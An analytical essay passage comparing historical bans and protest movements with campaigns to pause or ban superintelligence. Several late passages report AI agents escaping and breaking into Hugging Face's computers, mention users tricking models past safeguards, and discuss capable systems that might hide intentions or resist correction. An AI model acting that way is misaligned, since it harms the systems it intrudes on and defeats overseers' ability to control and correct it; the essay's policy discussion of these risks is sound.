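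This helps to explain why the liquor rules of 1933 count as long-lived but achieved less than Fosdick and Scott had hoped. According to the American Prospect article, some states allowed drinkers to be served only at tables, because standing at a bar was thought to encourage excess. Most such restrictions weakened after the Second World War, while advertising grew more aggressive. Drinking rose from about 1.6 gallons of pure alcohol per person in 1940 to 2.7 in 1975. Prosperity may have contributed, but MacCoun and Reuter seem right to worry that a legal industry keeps lobbying after the campaigners for strict rules have stopped. Caulkins similarly concludes that American voters and legislators have tended to choose business-friendly forms of cannabis legalisation, with lower taxes and fewer rules than public health experts would like.

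MacCoun and Reuter judge a drug policy by total harm, which they calculate by multiplying the average harm per use by the amount of use. If legalisation halved the average harm but tripled the amount of use, total harm would rise by half. They expected full legalisation of cocaine, heroin and marijuana to greatly reduce crime and deaths but also greatly increase addiction, and they did not think anyone could persuasively estimate the net effect.

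### Substitutes

People give up a banned product more easily if something else does the same job. Caulkins describes an American rule against selling walk-behind lawn mowers that lack a control to stop the blade when the user lets go. Nobody smuggles the old kind, because the safer ones cut grass just as well. Yamanaka's stem cells provided a similar substitute for research cloning, though only ten years after Dolly.

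Norway is an exception here too. Most of the replacement machines came in 2009 or later, so for well over a year most shops had no comparable machine, and few players moved to other games.

A legal supply abroad can also sustain a ban. Many countries forbid paying donors for blood plasma and then fail to collect enough from volunteers. According to Roth, they make up the shortfall by buying plasma products from the United States, which pays its donors. Without those imports, their hospitals would probably demand a change in the law. Similarly, couples from countries that ban surrogacy can hire a surrogate in California.

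Roth and Wang argue that a ban is especially ineffective when the same trade is legal somewhere accessible. That is true of stopping the practice, but whether the ban lasts depends on whether the government wants the money being spent elsewhere. American states whose residents bought lottery tickets across the border wanted the revenue and legalised lotteries. Countries that import plasma object to the payment itself and accept it happening abroad.

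### Who could see the harm

Decriminalisation in Oregon and British Columbia best supports the idea that whether a reform lasts depends on what voters can see. Caulkins suggests, cautiously, that lowering penalties for possession may change where people use drugs, and how visibly, more than how much they use. If so, a policy could leave total harm about the same and still look like a disaster to anyone walking through the city centre. The fall in arrests mattered mostly to people other voters rarely met.

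MacCoun and Reuter foresaw a similar problem with full legalisation. They thought poor urban neighbourhoods might gain a lot from the end of drug violence, while middle-class families would mainly notice a higher risk that their children would use drugs. As liberals, they were willing to accept a somewhat worse overall outcome if it moved harm away from the poor, but they recognised that many voters were not.

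The political scientist Kenneth Meier argued that "nobody will stand up for sin", so people who use drugs without much trouble keep quiet about it, according to New Times' *Arresting Sin* (1999). He thought politicians then rely on the police, who overestimate the problem because they mostly meet the users in the worst trouble.

Gambling in Italy may be another example. *Antigambling Policies* finds that national law often liberalises gambling while regional and municipal authorities restrict it. A plausible reason is that the national treasury collects much of the money, while towns deal with the gamblers directly.

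But visible harm did not end Prohibition by itself, since voters still chose Hoover, who defended the ban, in 1928.

### How wide the ban was

A wide ban seems less likely to last than a narrow one when the extra things it covers are ones many people already enjoy. Prohibition's 0.5% alcohol limit turned beer drinkers into opponents. The bans that Norway placed on one kind of gambling machine and Britain placed on the birth of cloned children were narrower, and they lasted. Germany and Canada ban cloning for both birth and research, and their wide bans have lasted too, but few Canadians were cloning embryos in the first place.

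Some narrow rules have the effect of a ban without being a full ban. Since 1978 the United States has required blood products from paid donors to be labeled as such, and Caulkins notes that almost nobody wants to buy them. Singapore bans the sale and import of most chewing gum but not the chewing of it. Neither rule requires the police to search homes for gum or ask how patients were treated.

*Regulating Vice* (2007), a book on alcohol, nicotine, drugs, gambling and commercial sex, proposes that a policy should work tolerably well whether people are fully rational or suffer lapses of self-control. Norway's loss limits come close to meeting this standard, since they barely affect careful gamblers. A total ban also deprives careful gamblers of a pleasure, so many people who gamble harmlessly have a reason to want it repealed.

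### Whether services or a regulator stood ready

Portugal built up treatment before it lifted penalties, while Oregon lifted penalties about 18 months before most of the treatment money arrived. That contrast is the strongest evidence that preparation helps harm reduction last. Britain's experience with cloning also supports this, because its embryo regulator already inspected the laboratories.

Switzerland tested heroin treatment before expanding it. In January 1994 it opened clinics that gave heroin to addicts whom other treatments had failed. Patients could choose their dose and inject up to three times a day, so they had no reason to buy on the street. More than 800 people took part. The American Prospect article reports that 70% were still in treatment after a year and a half, and that the share with permanent jobs rose from 14% to 32%. The trial's design was weak, and the patients also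 received psychological and social help, so the heroin may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the government had working clinics and trial results when it approved a large expansion in 1997.

American needle exchange had almost none of this preparation and still lasted. It could grow one site at a time, whereas a change to possession law applies to a whole state at once. Preparation probably matters most for reforms that cannot start small.

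### Sin, health and violence

Political scientists have a different explanation, based on how people describe the practice. They use the term "morality policy" for issues on which value conflicts matter more than the practical design of a policy (Knill, 2013, *The Study of Morality Policy*). *Status politics is the origin of morality policy* (Wendell and Tatalovich, 2023) explains a distinction Meier drew when he coined the term. In the "politics of sin", everyone condemns the practice, as with heroin, and no politician gains by defending it, whereas on issues such as abortion both sides have a case they can make in public. Meier concluded that opponents of a sin law have to change the subject to something they can respectably defend.

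Needle exchange fits this well, since British ministers could defend it as protection against HIV. Kreitzer, Kane and Mooney (2019), in *The Evolution of Morality Policy Debate*, go further and argue that no policy is inherently a moral issue, but becomes one or stops being one as the dominant arguments about it change.

Euchner, Heichel and colleagues (2013), in *From 'morality' policy to 'normal' policy*, examined how drugs and gambling were debated and regulated in Germany and the Netherlands. Moral arguments were once prominent in both countries and later faded. Changes in the arguments were closely connected with changes in regulation, though not in every case. It is still unclear which came first, since politicians who have already decided to license casinos for the revenue have good reason to stop making moral arguments.

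A new frame does not always lead to a looser law, either. In Sweden, describing prostitution as men's violence against women supported a new ban. Studlar and Burns (2015), in *Toward the permissive society?*, found that 24 Western democracies had generally become more permissive on abortion, euthanasia and three other issues since the Second World War, but that the countries differed widely.

Beliefs can also end a ban that has none of the usual practical problems, so customers, taxes and smuggling alone can't fully explain why bans end. Caulkins notes that laws against sodomy created essentially no black market. Even so, the share of the world's population living under them fell from 74% in 1969 to 27% in 2018.

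### The bans nobody remembers

There are about as many explanations as disputes, so a writer can make almost any explanation look right by treating the cases that don't fit as exceptions. The cases also influenced one another. Several American states copied their neighbours' lotteries, and legislators elsewhere avoided drug reform because of what happened in Oregon.

MacCoun and Reuter's earlier article, *Interpreting Dutch Cannabis Policy* (1997), defended reasoning from such cases by arguing that several flawed analogies can still support the same conclusion. This works fairly well for their claim about penalties and promotion, because the Dutch, American and Australian evidence has different flaws. Among the explanations for why bans end, government revenue has the most supporting cases, but nearly all of them are American. The six disputes are better for disproving sweeping claims. Norway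 shows that bans on popular vices don't always fail, and American needle exchange shows that harm reduction doesn't need a friendly national government.

Caulkins explains that a sample of famous disputes makes bans look weak because successful bans create no troublesome illegal market and so are easy to overlook. Various American laws forbid horse meat, haggis, fugu fish and lawn darts, and organized crime makes little money from any of them. But a ban that people obey isn't necessarily effective. Hardly any Americans ate fugu before it was banned, so that ban may have prevented very little.

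Fireworks make a better test, because many people want them. Caulkins reports that American bans appear to have reduced harm, notably eye injuries, without creating an illegal market nearly as large as the one for cannabis. States have nevertheless lifted almost all their own limits on consumer fireworks in recent decades.

Caulkins found that research on lifting bans concentrates heavily on drugs and alcohol, the cases that make bans look worst. A fairer study would start with a complete list, such as every product the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has ever banned, and then check which bans survived and what happened to injuries.

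## Whether radical demands help or hurt moderate ones

A campaign for a ban can fail and still do some good if it makes milder rules easier to pass. PauseAI US tells donors to expect most of its benefits to come this way. But such a campaign could also make milder rules harder to pass. Sociologists have studied both possibilities since the 1980s, mostly in movements where some groups blocked roads, damaged property or took up arms.

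### How a radical wing could help or hurt

Suppose one group wants to ban cars from a city centre and another wants a lower speed limit there. Next to a ban, the speed limit looks modest, so drivers who would have grumbled about it may accept it. Talk of a ban may also widen the range of demands that people treat as normal, which activists call shifting the Overton window. If the first group starts blocking junctions, the council may offer the speed limit to calm things down. Chenoweth and Schock describe this last mechanism as a political crisis that officials resolve in the moderates' favour.

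The radicals could also hurt the moderates. Drivers may decide that both groups simply hate cars, and shopkeepers who backed the speed limit may withdraw their support. If the police crack down on every protest, parents who would have come to a peaceful rally may stay at home. The two groups may also spend their energy attacking each other, as PauseAI and PauseAI US have begun to do. But a public quarrel can sometimes help. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the women's movement in Texas, where moderates won a hearing from politicians partly by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals.

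### Donations to civil rights groups

In his original 1984 study, Haines tracked the money that American civil rights groups received between 1957 and 1970. He later extended it into a book on seven organisations, which a review in Southern Changes ranks from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee. Haines found that white donors gave more to the moderate groups as other parts of the movement became more radical, though many people had assumed that Black Power and the urban riots had frightened those donors away.

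Haines admitted that the income figures had gaps. Many other events in the 1960s could have influenced donors. Voters may also have reacted differently from donors. Chenoweth and Schock cite work by Omar Wasow on thousands of American counties, which found that people living near violent protests became more likely to vote Republican, while nonviolent protests helped the Democrats.

Money can also change what a moderate group does. Francis (2019), in *The price of civil rights*, argues that a large funder had used its influence decades earlier to shift the agenda of the NAACP, one of Haines's seven groups.

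### Aims and tactics tested separately

In real movements, radical aims and radical tactics often go together. Simpson and colleagues separated them in two online experiments. Each participant read about one protest group and then about a second, moderate group. Only the first group's aims and tactics varied between participants, in four combinations.

In the animal rights experiment, with 1,116 people, the first activist group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals, which is close to the split between harm reducers and abolitionists. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, with 1,656 people, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil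 fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The table shows average support for the unchanging moderate group.

| What participants had read about the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
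| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about a quarter of a point in the first experiment and four points in the second. Both gains were small but statistically significant. Radical aims had no significant effect on support in either experiment. The researchers suspect that people outside a movement trust a group's actions more than its stated aims.

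Radical aims reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, wanting a total ban cut average support for that group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. Support for the wider cause did not change in either experiment.

The design probably favours the moderates. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast, and nobody was trying to convince them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that opponents who convinced people of this outside the laboratory could shrink the effect or even reverse it.

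### Just Stop Oil and other climate protests

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas licences, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week by climbing the gantries above it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Social Change Lab, which carried out the research, reports that the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

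That rise proves little by itself, because a UN climate summit was in the news during the same fortnight and the survey had no comparison group. Better evidence is that support for Friends of the Earth rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Those people did not become keener on climate policies. If anything, greater awareness went with slightly less support for these policies, though this could easily be chance. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest, quotes a larger rise, from 50.4% to 53.7%, but according to Social Change Lab, that figure measures support for Friends of the Earth's goals.

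Other researchers have failed to find the effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with protests such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists, the movement and policies such as a carbon tax, and support for a more moderate group did not rise. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results. Radicals increased support for the moderates in a British study of 485 people, but lowered support for themselves in an American study of 455.

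There is more agreement that disruptive protesters make themselves unpopular. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of activists who held placards, but they did not turn against the wider climate movement.

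Protests may still reduce support for the specific thing protesters demand. Clara Vandeweerdt told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that people who saw coverage of activists blocking a road over plans for new Danish motorways became more likely to support the motorways, even though such coverage generally made people rank climate change as more important. Her later British study, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used 100 news articles drawn at random from two years of coverage, which makes it more realistic than most experiments. Its preliminary results are more encouraging for the protesters.

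### Armed wings

Few studies look at whether movements won. Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government or win independence. Of the 48 with an armed group operating at the same time, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% of the 58 without one. The gap could be due to chance, and it was still not statistically significant after they controlled for factors such as the type of government.

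They did find that campaigns alongside an armed group drew about 50,000 participants on average, against about 100,000 for those without one, after allowing for the size of the country. Bigger campaigns succeeded more often, so violence may hurt campaigns by reducing participation. Causation could also run the other way, with small, struggling campaigns driving some of their members to take up arms. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) adds that a violent flank makes government repression both more likely and more severe. Chenoweth's *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023) reviews the later research and concludes that organised armed violence seems to reduce a movement's chances, while the effect of unarmed violence, such as rioting, is less clear.

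Chenoweth and Schock also cite a study closer to ordinary politics, William Gamson's random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. Gamson found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group pursued the same interests.

### Radical aims pursued politely

The AI debate mostly involves radical aims rather than radical tactics. Sanders and Casar put a permanent ban on superintelligence in a bill, though it is about as far-reaching a demand as anyone could make of the industry. ControlAI does not organise demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and PauseAI US says it follows the law and does not work with Stop AI, a more confrontational group. These campaigners belong in the row of the table above for radical aims and peaceful tactics, where support for the moderates was only slightly higher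 than in the row above it. Experiments on stone-throwing and blocked motorways are therefore weak support for PauseAI US's pitch to donors.

Historical cases give a little more support to the idea that radical demands help moderate ones. Chenoweth and Schock cite studies suggesting that radical feminists strengthened the bargaining position of the mainstream National Organization for Women, and that employers began to negotiate over the eight-hour day only after socialist unions had mobilised. But each is a single case interpreted afterwards, and employers may have been responding to the unions' strikes as well as their radical aims. Politicians and employers who have to bargain may also respond to an extreme demand differently from people answering a survey.

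Some AI protesters have gone further. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) reported on December 2 that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. A hunger strike is drastic but mainly endangers the striker, so it has little in common with the tactics in the experiments. Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

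People can still associate a peaceful group with one person's violence. After the April petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the arrested man had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) describes US intelligence documents that warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres, and argues that such language helps silence ordinary critics. Jacobin is a socialist magazine with little sympathy for the industry, but it describes the kind of deliberate association that Simpson and colleagues thought could reverse the effect.

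Moderate groups have responded by keeping their distance. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that he worries about popular campaigning more generally, because AI safety advocates could lose their credibility as experts if they do it badly.

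Experiments on AI have so far tested messages more than protests. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk, the pause advocates' central concern, came last in every demographic group. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concludes that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise over it.

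Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservative and liberal focus groups both responded well to a case for safety guardrails that began with current concerns such as jobs, moved on to OpenAI's escaped agents and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how the public would react. None of this work shows whether hearing a demand for a ban makes people more willing to accept an audit.

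### From a survey to a law

A moderate group can make a clear gain in a survey without gaining enough votes to change the law. Support for Friends of the Earth rose by 2.6 percentage points, which would be 26 people in a district of 1,000 voters. If one in ten of them cared enough to switch parties over the issue, two or three votes would change. The Anti-Saloon League's power came from voters who would switch, and a survey question about support doesn't measure how many would.

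*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* cites a 2003 review by Paul Burstein, which found that public opinion played a significant role in 75% of cases of policy change. But a politician also needs a reason to act on one issue before all the others. da Rui and Fournes recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but said she could not act without public support. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) says that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 backed its campaign. That is impressive for a small group, but British law still does not restrict superintelligence.

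Just Stop Oil shows how hard it is to assign credit when a demand succeeds. It ended its campaign in 2025, saying it had achieved its aim of stopping new oil and gas licences in the United Kingdom. Grist reports that dozens of its protesters had by then faced jail. The Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, and nobody can show whether it would have made that promise without the protests. Meanwhile, Parliament had passed a law giving the police much wider powers over demonstrations, including those held by Friends of the Earth. According to Drilled, the law was an explicit reaction to disruptive climate protest.

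In the United States, California, New York and Illinois had all passed their AI laws before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, so the bill can't have helped them pass. The 2023 letter might have, but California's 2025 law required less than the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, which one wouldn't expect if calls for a pause were making stronger demands more acceptable. Reformers became bolder in 2026. By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and pause advocates may have made that easier to propose. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which could have caused the same change without any protest.

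## Which lessons carry over to AI

Most people who call for a ban on superintelligence want the ban itself, regardless of how their demand affects the moderates. Some defend it by pointing to technologies that people could have built but did not.

### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected many examples of abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include nuclear-powered aeroplanes, weapons meant to change the weather, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a proposal by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because dangerous weapons become famous and the ones nobody built are mostly forgotten. People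 also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

Caulkins made much the same point about forgotten bans. Maas's list needs similar caution, because many of its cases have little to do with fear of harm. English builders ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also includes early electric cars, which he says lost ground because drivers found petrol engines more masculine, though weak batteries are an obvious alternative explanation.

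Maas did not think restraint over AI would be easy. The technologies that a country gave up unilaterally were often slow and uncertain to develop, with no profitable uses along the way. Often a single institution controlled them, or the public disliked them. Writing a few months before ChatGPT came out, he judged these features absent or weaker in AI. The votes against data centres suggest that the public has since become warier, but AI has also become much more profitable. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the essay for an online forum, Maas added that he did not yet think restraint was warranted.

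The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of the risk to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven plausible cases that the group had not investigated and three that it had: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

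In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from these three cases. Social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and scientists have the most influence early on. But a norm among scientists can also collapse quickly. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper in 2006 on cooling the planet with aerosols, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years. Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted. Geoengineering might save the world trillions of dollars a year, but no company could collect most of that money, whereas AI companies can charge their customers.

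A related debate is over whether protest has ever stopped a technology. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight over Sweden, meant to test equipment for a geoengineering experiment, after the Indigenous Saami Council and environmental groups objected. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years from the late 1990s, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Sceptics answer that none of these industries mattered as much to competition between great powers as AI does. It is also hard to separate the effect of protest from other events, such as the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which turned German politicians against nuclear power. Many people also think some of these protesters were wrong about the danger, which makes them an awkward model.

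### Human cloning as a precedent

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence sometimes point out that no human clones are known to exist, and that preventing them did not require a world police force. They infer that a strong taboo could also prevent superintelligence.

There are serious objections to comparing an AI pause with the ban on human cloning. Several rich companies are trying to build superintelligence, whereas no large company ever tried to clone people. Someone who cloned a child would have to start again for the next one, but anyone who has a finished AI model can copy it. Many people also feel disgust at the idea of cloning a baby, and few feel it towards a chatbot.

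The history of cloning further weakens it as a precedent for an AI pause. The danger and the lack of customers probably did more than the taboo to prevent human cloning, and a similar taboo did not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos. Scientists also agreed that cloning a person was unsafe because they had seen cloning fail so often in animals. AI researchers have no comparable record, only misbehaviour in weaker models, and they disagree about what it predicts.

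*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a presentation of a draft treaty, uses history more modestly. It cites precedents such as the Montreal Protocol, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, to answer people who think regulating AI development is a crazy idea, but it does not suggest that a ban would be normal or easy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and reached a similar view. An analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ a lot, because it can show what will not work. The disputes over drink, drugs, gambling, cloning and sex work can be useful in the same way.

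### Drawing the ban narrowly

Prohibition turned beer drinkers into opponents, and the total ban on cloning lost senators who would have voted to ban cloned births. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes a compromise that Representative Brian Kerns proposed in 2001, which would have outlawed cloning only if the person doing it intended to implant the embryo. In 2009 the Democrat Bart Stupak introduced another total ban. Sixty Republicans but only two other Democrats co-sponsored his bill, and it never reached a vote in the House.

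A narrow AI ban would cover superintelligence and leave alone the products that people already use. The Sanders–Casar bill may go further because of its list of "precursor" abilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try harder to spare ordinary users in the treaty they drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which firmly supports a ban. Their treaty would let people go on using existing models and let specialised systems such as self-driving cars keep improving, but it would forbid large new training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence.

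Even so, the treaty has to forbid much more than superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before that point, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a dangerous model is very hard to control once it exists. Brownback and Weldon made the same argument about cloned embryos, but Britain could answer it because its regulator licensed the laboratories. No regulator has that kind of control over AI developers, so the argument for a wide ban is stronger for AI now than it was for cloning in Britain. An AI ban might therefore keep the support of ordinary users, but it would be hard to keep narrow for developers.

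### Acting before the users and the money arrive

Governments can ban something more easily before many people use it or profit from it, though Norway's slot machine ban shows that a later ban is sometimes possible. Nobody uses superintelligence yet, so today's customers would lose nothing from a ban, but investors would lose a great deal. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI treaty, expects companies to gain political power and use it against limits, and people to come to depend on AI at work and at home. He thinks the companies' influence could be reversed, but that public dependence would be difficult to undo.

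One argument is that the chance to pause AI has mostly gone. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power as an example of a valuable technology that regulation held back for decades. A reader commented that AI pays off much faster. A company can train and release a model within a year and probably break even a few years later, so regulators will face an industry that can already show its benefits.

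That is largely true of chatbots, but less true of superintelligence. Washington once relied on the liquor tax, and Prohibition became affordable when the income tax could replace it. Governments do not yet seem to rely on any special tax on AI. They value AI more as a source of national power, which may be harder to give up than revenue. For AI, the nearest equivalent of the income tax would be proof that rival countries had stopped too.

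### Regulators and promises

Portugal and Britain had services or a regulator in place before they changed the law, but Oregon did not. In preparing for an AI pause, the United States is closer to Oregon, because no agency routinely checks what companies are training. Scher and colleagues would therefore build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures between countries. Barnett suggests that governments start by requiring reports on AI abilities, incidents and chip stocks. They could later add audits and permanent inspectors, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

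Pause advocates could reply that there is no time to prepare. Needle exchanges in the United States succeeded with almost no preparation, but they could open one at a time. A pause that began with one company would mostly help its competitors.

Reformers have a different reason to be careful about the agencies they create. Korzekwa observes that regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them responsible for blocking something useful. He says that safety rules have made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. An AI agency set up to reduce harm could therefore move gradually towards a ban that no legislature had chosen. PauseAI might welcome that, but Amodei might not, because he wants AI's medical benefits.

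Oregon and British Columbia also suggest that reformers should promise only results that they can measure and control. This lesson is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can count the disasters that a law prevented. Campaigners can more safely promise a specific step, such as an audit of every large developer or an end to training runs above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, favours limits on the computing power used in training, partly because officials can measure it. The paper argues that tests of a model's abilities would miss dangers that nobody had thought of.

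A government can measure whether it has kept a promise to limit computing power, but computing power only roughly indicates danger. It could keep every training run under the limit and still see a harmful model appear. It could also prevent a catastrophe and be unable to prove it, and after ten years without one, voters might reasonably ask why the limit was still there.

### Allies and company money

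Scher and colleagues hope to attract people who do not fear that AI will escape human control. They argue that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the risk of war. Judy Norsigian made a similar bargain with conservatives over cloning, but it broke down because the partners ultimately wanted different laws. An AI coalition could likewise agree on a halt but disagree about when to lift it. The treaty's suggested conditions for lifting it include a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues add that governments may want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. Each new ally could bring another condition, so a researcher who wanted a five-year pause might find that unions wanted a twenty-year one.

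Companies are useful allies when a rule suits their business. DuPont, a leading maker of the gases that damage the ozone layer, came to support international limits in the 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes. The leading AI companies have no substitute to sell, so they are more likely to support limits on the pace of development that also bind their rivals than to support a ban. That makes them natural allies of the reformers and opponents of the abolitionists.

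Moderates risk coming to depend on the industry they want to make safer. "Responsible gambling" became popular partly because it suited the gambling industry, and researchers rarely studied limits on the machines themselves. AI companies likewise prefer research on making their next model safe, including research done by AI, which assumes that there will be a next model. But the comparison is only partly fair, because a bookmaker earns much of its money from the people it harms, while an AI company gains nothing when its agents break into another company's computers. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each keeps racing because it expects the others to. If that is right, companies might sincerely support rules that slow everyone down, and moderates could work with them without being captured.

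### Safety, abstinence, public control and jobs

Framing the issue as one of safety has the best record. It allowed British ministers who disapproved of drugs to fund clean needles. In the AI debate, this framing helps reformers more than abolitionists, because most people expect a safety rule to make a product usable.

Abolitionists need people to accept that nobody should build superintelligence at all. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if you fear a machine that will destroy humanity, you should at least consider averting it. Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, adds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. Abolitionists demand abstinence, as temperance campaigners did, but they ask much less of the public because few people are in a position to build a superintelligence.

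Britain banned cloned births before anyone had confirmed one, which contradicts the claim in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But Parliament could describe exactly what it was banning, which was placing a certain kind of embryo in a woman. Lawmakers have no equally clear description of superintelligence, which is one reason the treaty and Al Ramiah's group use computing power instead.

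Casar's argument about public control, that no industry should decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, may be the most useful to both camps. Voters can agree with it without believing in any particular disaster, and it supports either licensing or a ban. It resembles the argument for the state liquor stores of 1933, which took decisions away from people who profited from sales. But many people distrust the government as much as they do the companies.

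The Centre for Future Generations found that arguments about jobs seem to mobilise more people than arguments about extinction. But they lead naturally to remedies such as retraining or a tax on automation, which a government could adopt without restricting the development of superintelligence. Campaigners who rely on arguments about jobs could end up like Butler, whose allies used her movement to pass laws she had not asked for.

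### A harm that might not come in instalments

Harm reduction depends on trial and error. When the early needle exchanges in Montreal and Vancouver had disappointing results, the cities could change the service and see whether it worked better.

Pause advocates do not think anyone could correct a mistake with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Korzekwa, who is more cautious, contrasts AI with nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so any reduction helps. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, even rules as strict and well enforced as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

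Suppose ten companies each try to build a superintelligence, and each has a separate 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 65%. Rules that stopped nine of the ten companies would cut it to 10%. A needle programme that reduced harm by as much would be a success, but here the remaining 10% is a chance that everyone dies. Scher and colleagues call a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, and note that governments impose strict safeguards against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

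One reply is that AI is less unusual than this assumes. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies as well. It cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises economic growth about tenfold. On that view a long halt would do enormous damage, and some of it would be irreversible too, because people would die for lack of new medicines.

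Another reply is that researchers need real systems to learn from. *AI pause will likely backfire* points out that MIRI spent years on theoretical AI safety work before powerful models existed, and now admits that it failed. MIRI could answer that its failure shows how hard the problem is. The treaty also weakens this objection, because researchers could still study today's models, which are far more capable than anything MIRI had at the time. But they could not study the next generation of models, which may be the ones that matter.

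Some harm from AI already comes gradually. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, members of Congress soon proposed a shutdown law. This is roughly how harm reduction is supposed to work. Scher and colleagues are unimpressed by the record, because developers still cannot reliably prevent much easier failures, such as users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They also doubt that society can simply adapt. Even if defenders could eventually protect every power grid from AI-assisted hackers, attackers might have the tools before then.

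The disagreement is mainly about whether a very capable system would fail in the same ways as weaker ones. If it would, developers could learn what they need to know from incident reports and audits. If a more capable system could hide its intentions or resist correction, a good record with weaker systems might be misleading. The older disputes can't settle this, because in all of them societies survived their mistakes. But anyone who takes seriously the risk of a system that hides its intentions or resists correction has a reason to want a ban that would make no sense for gambling or drugs.

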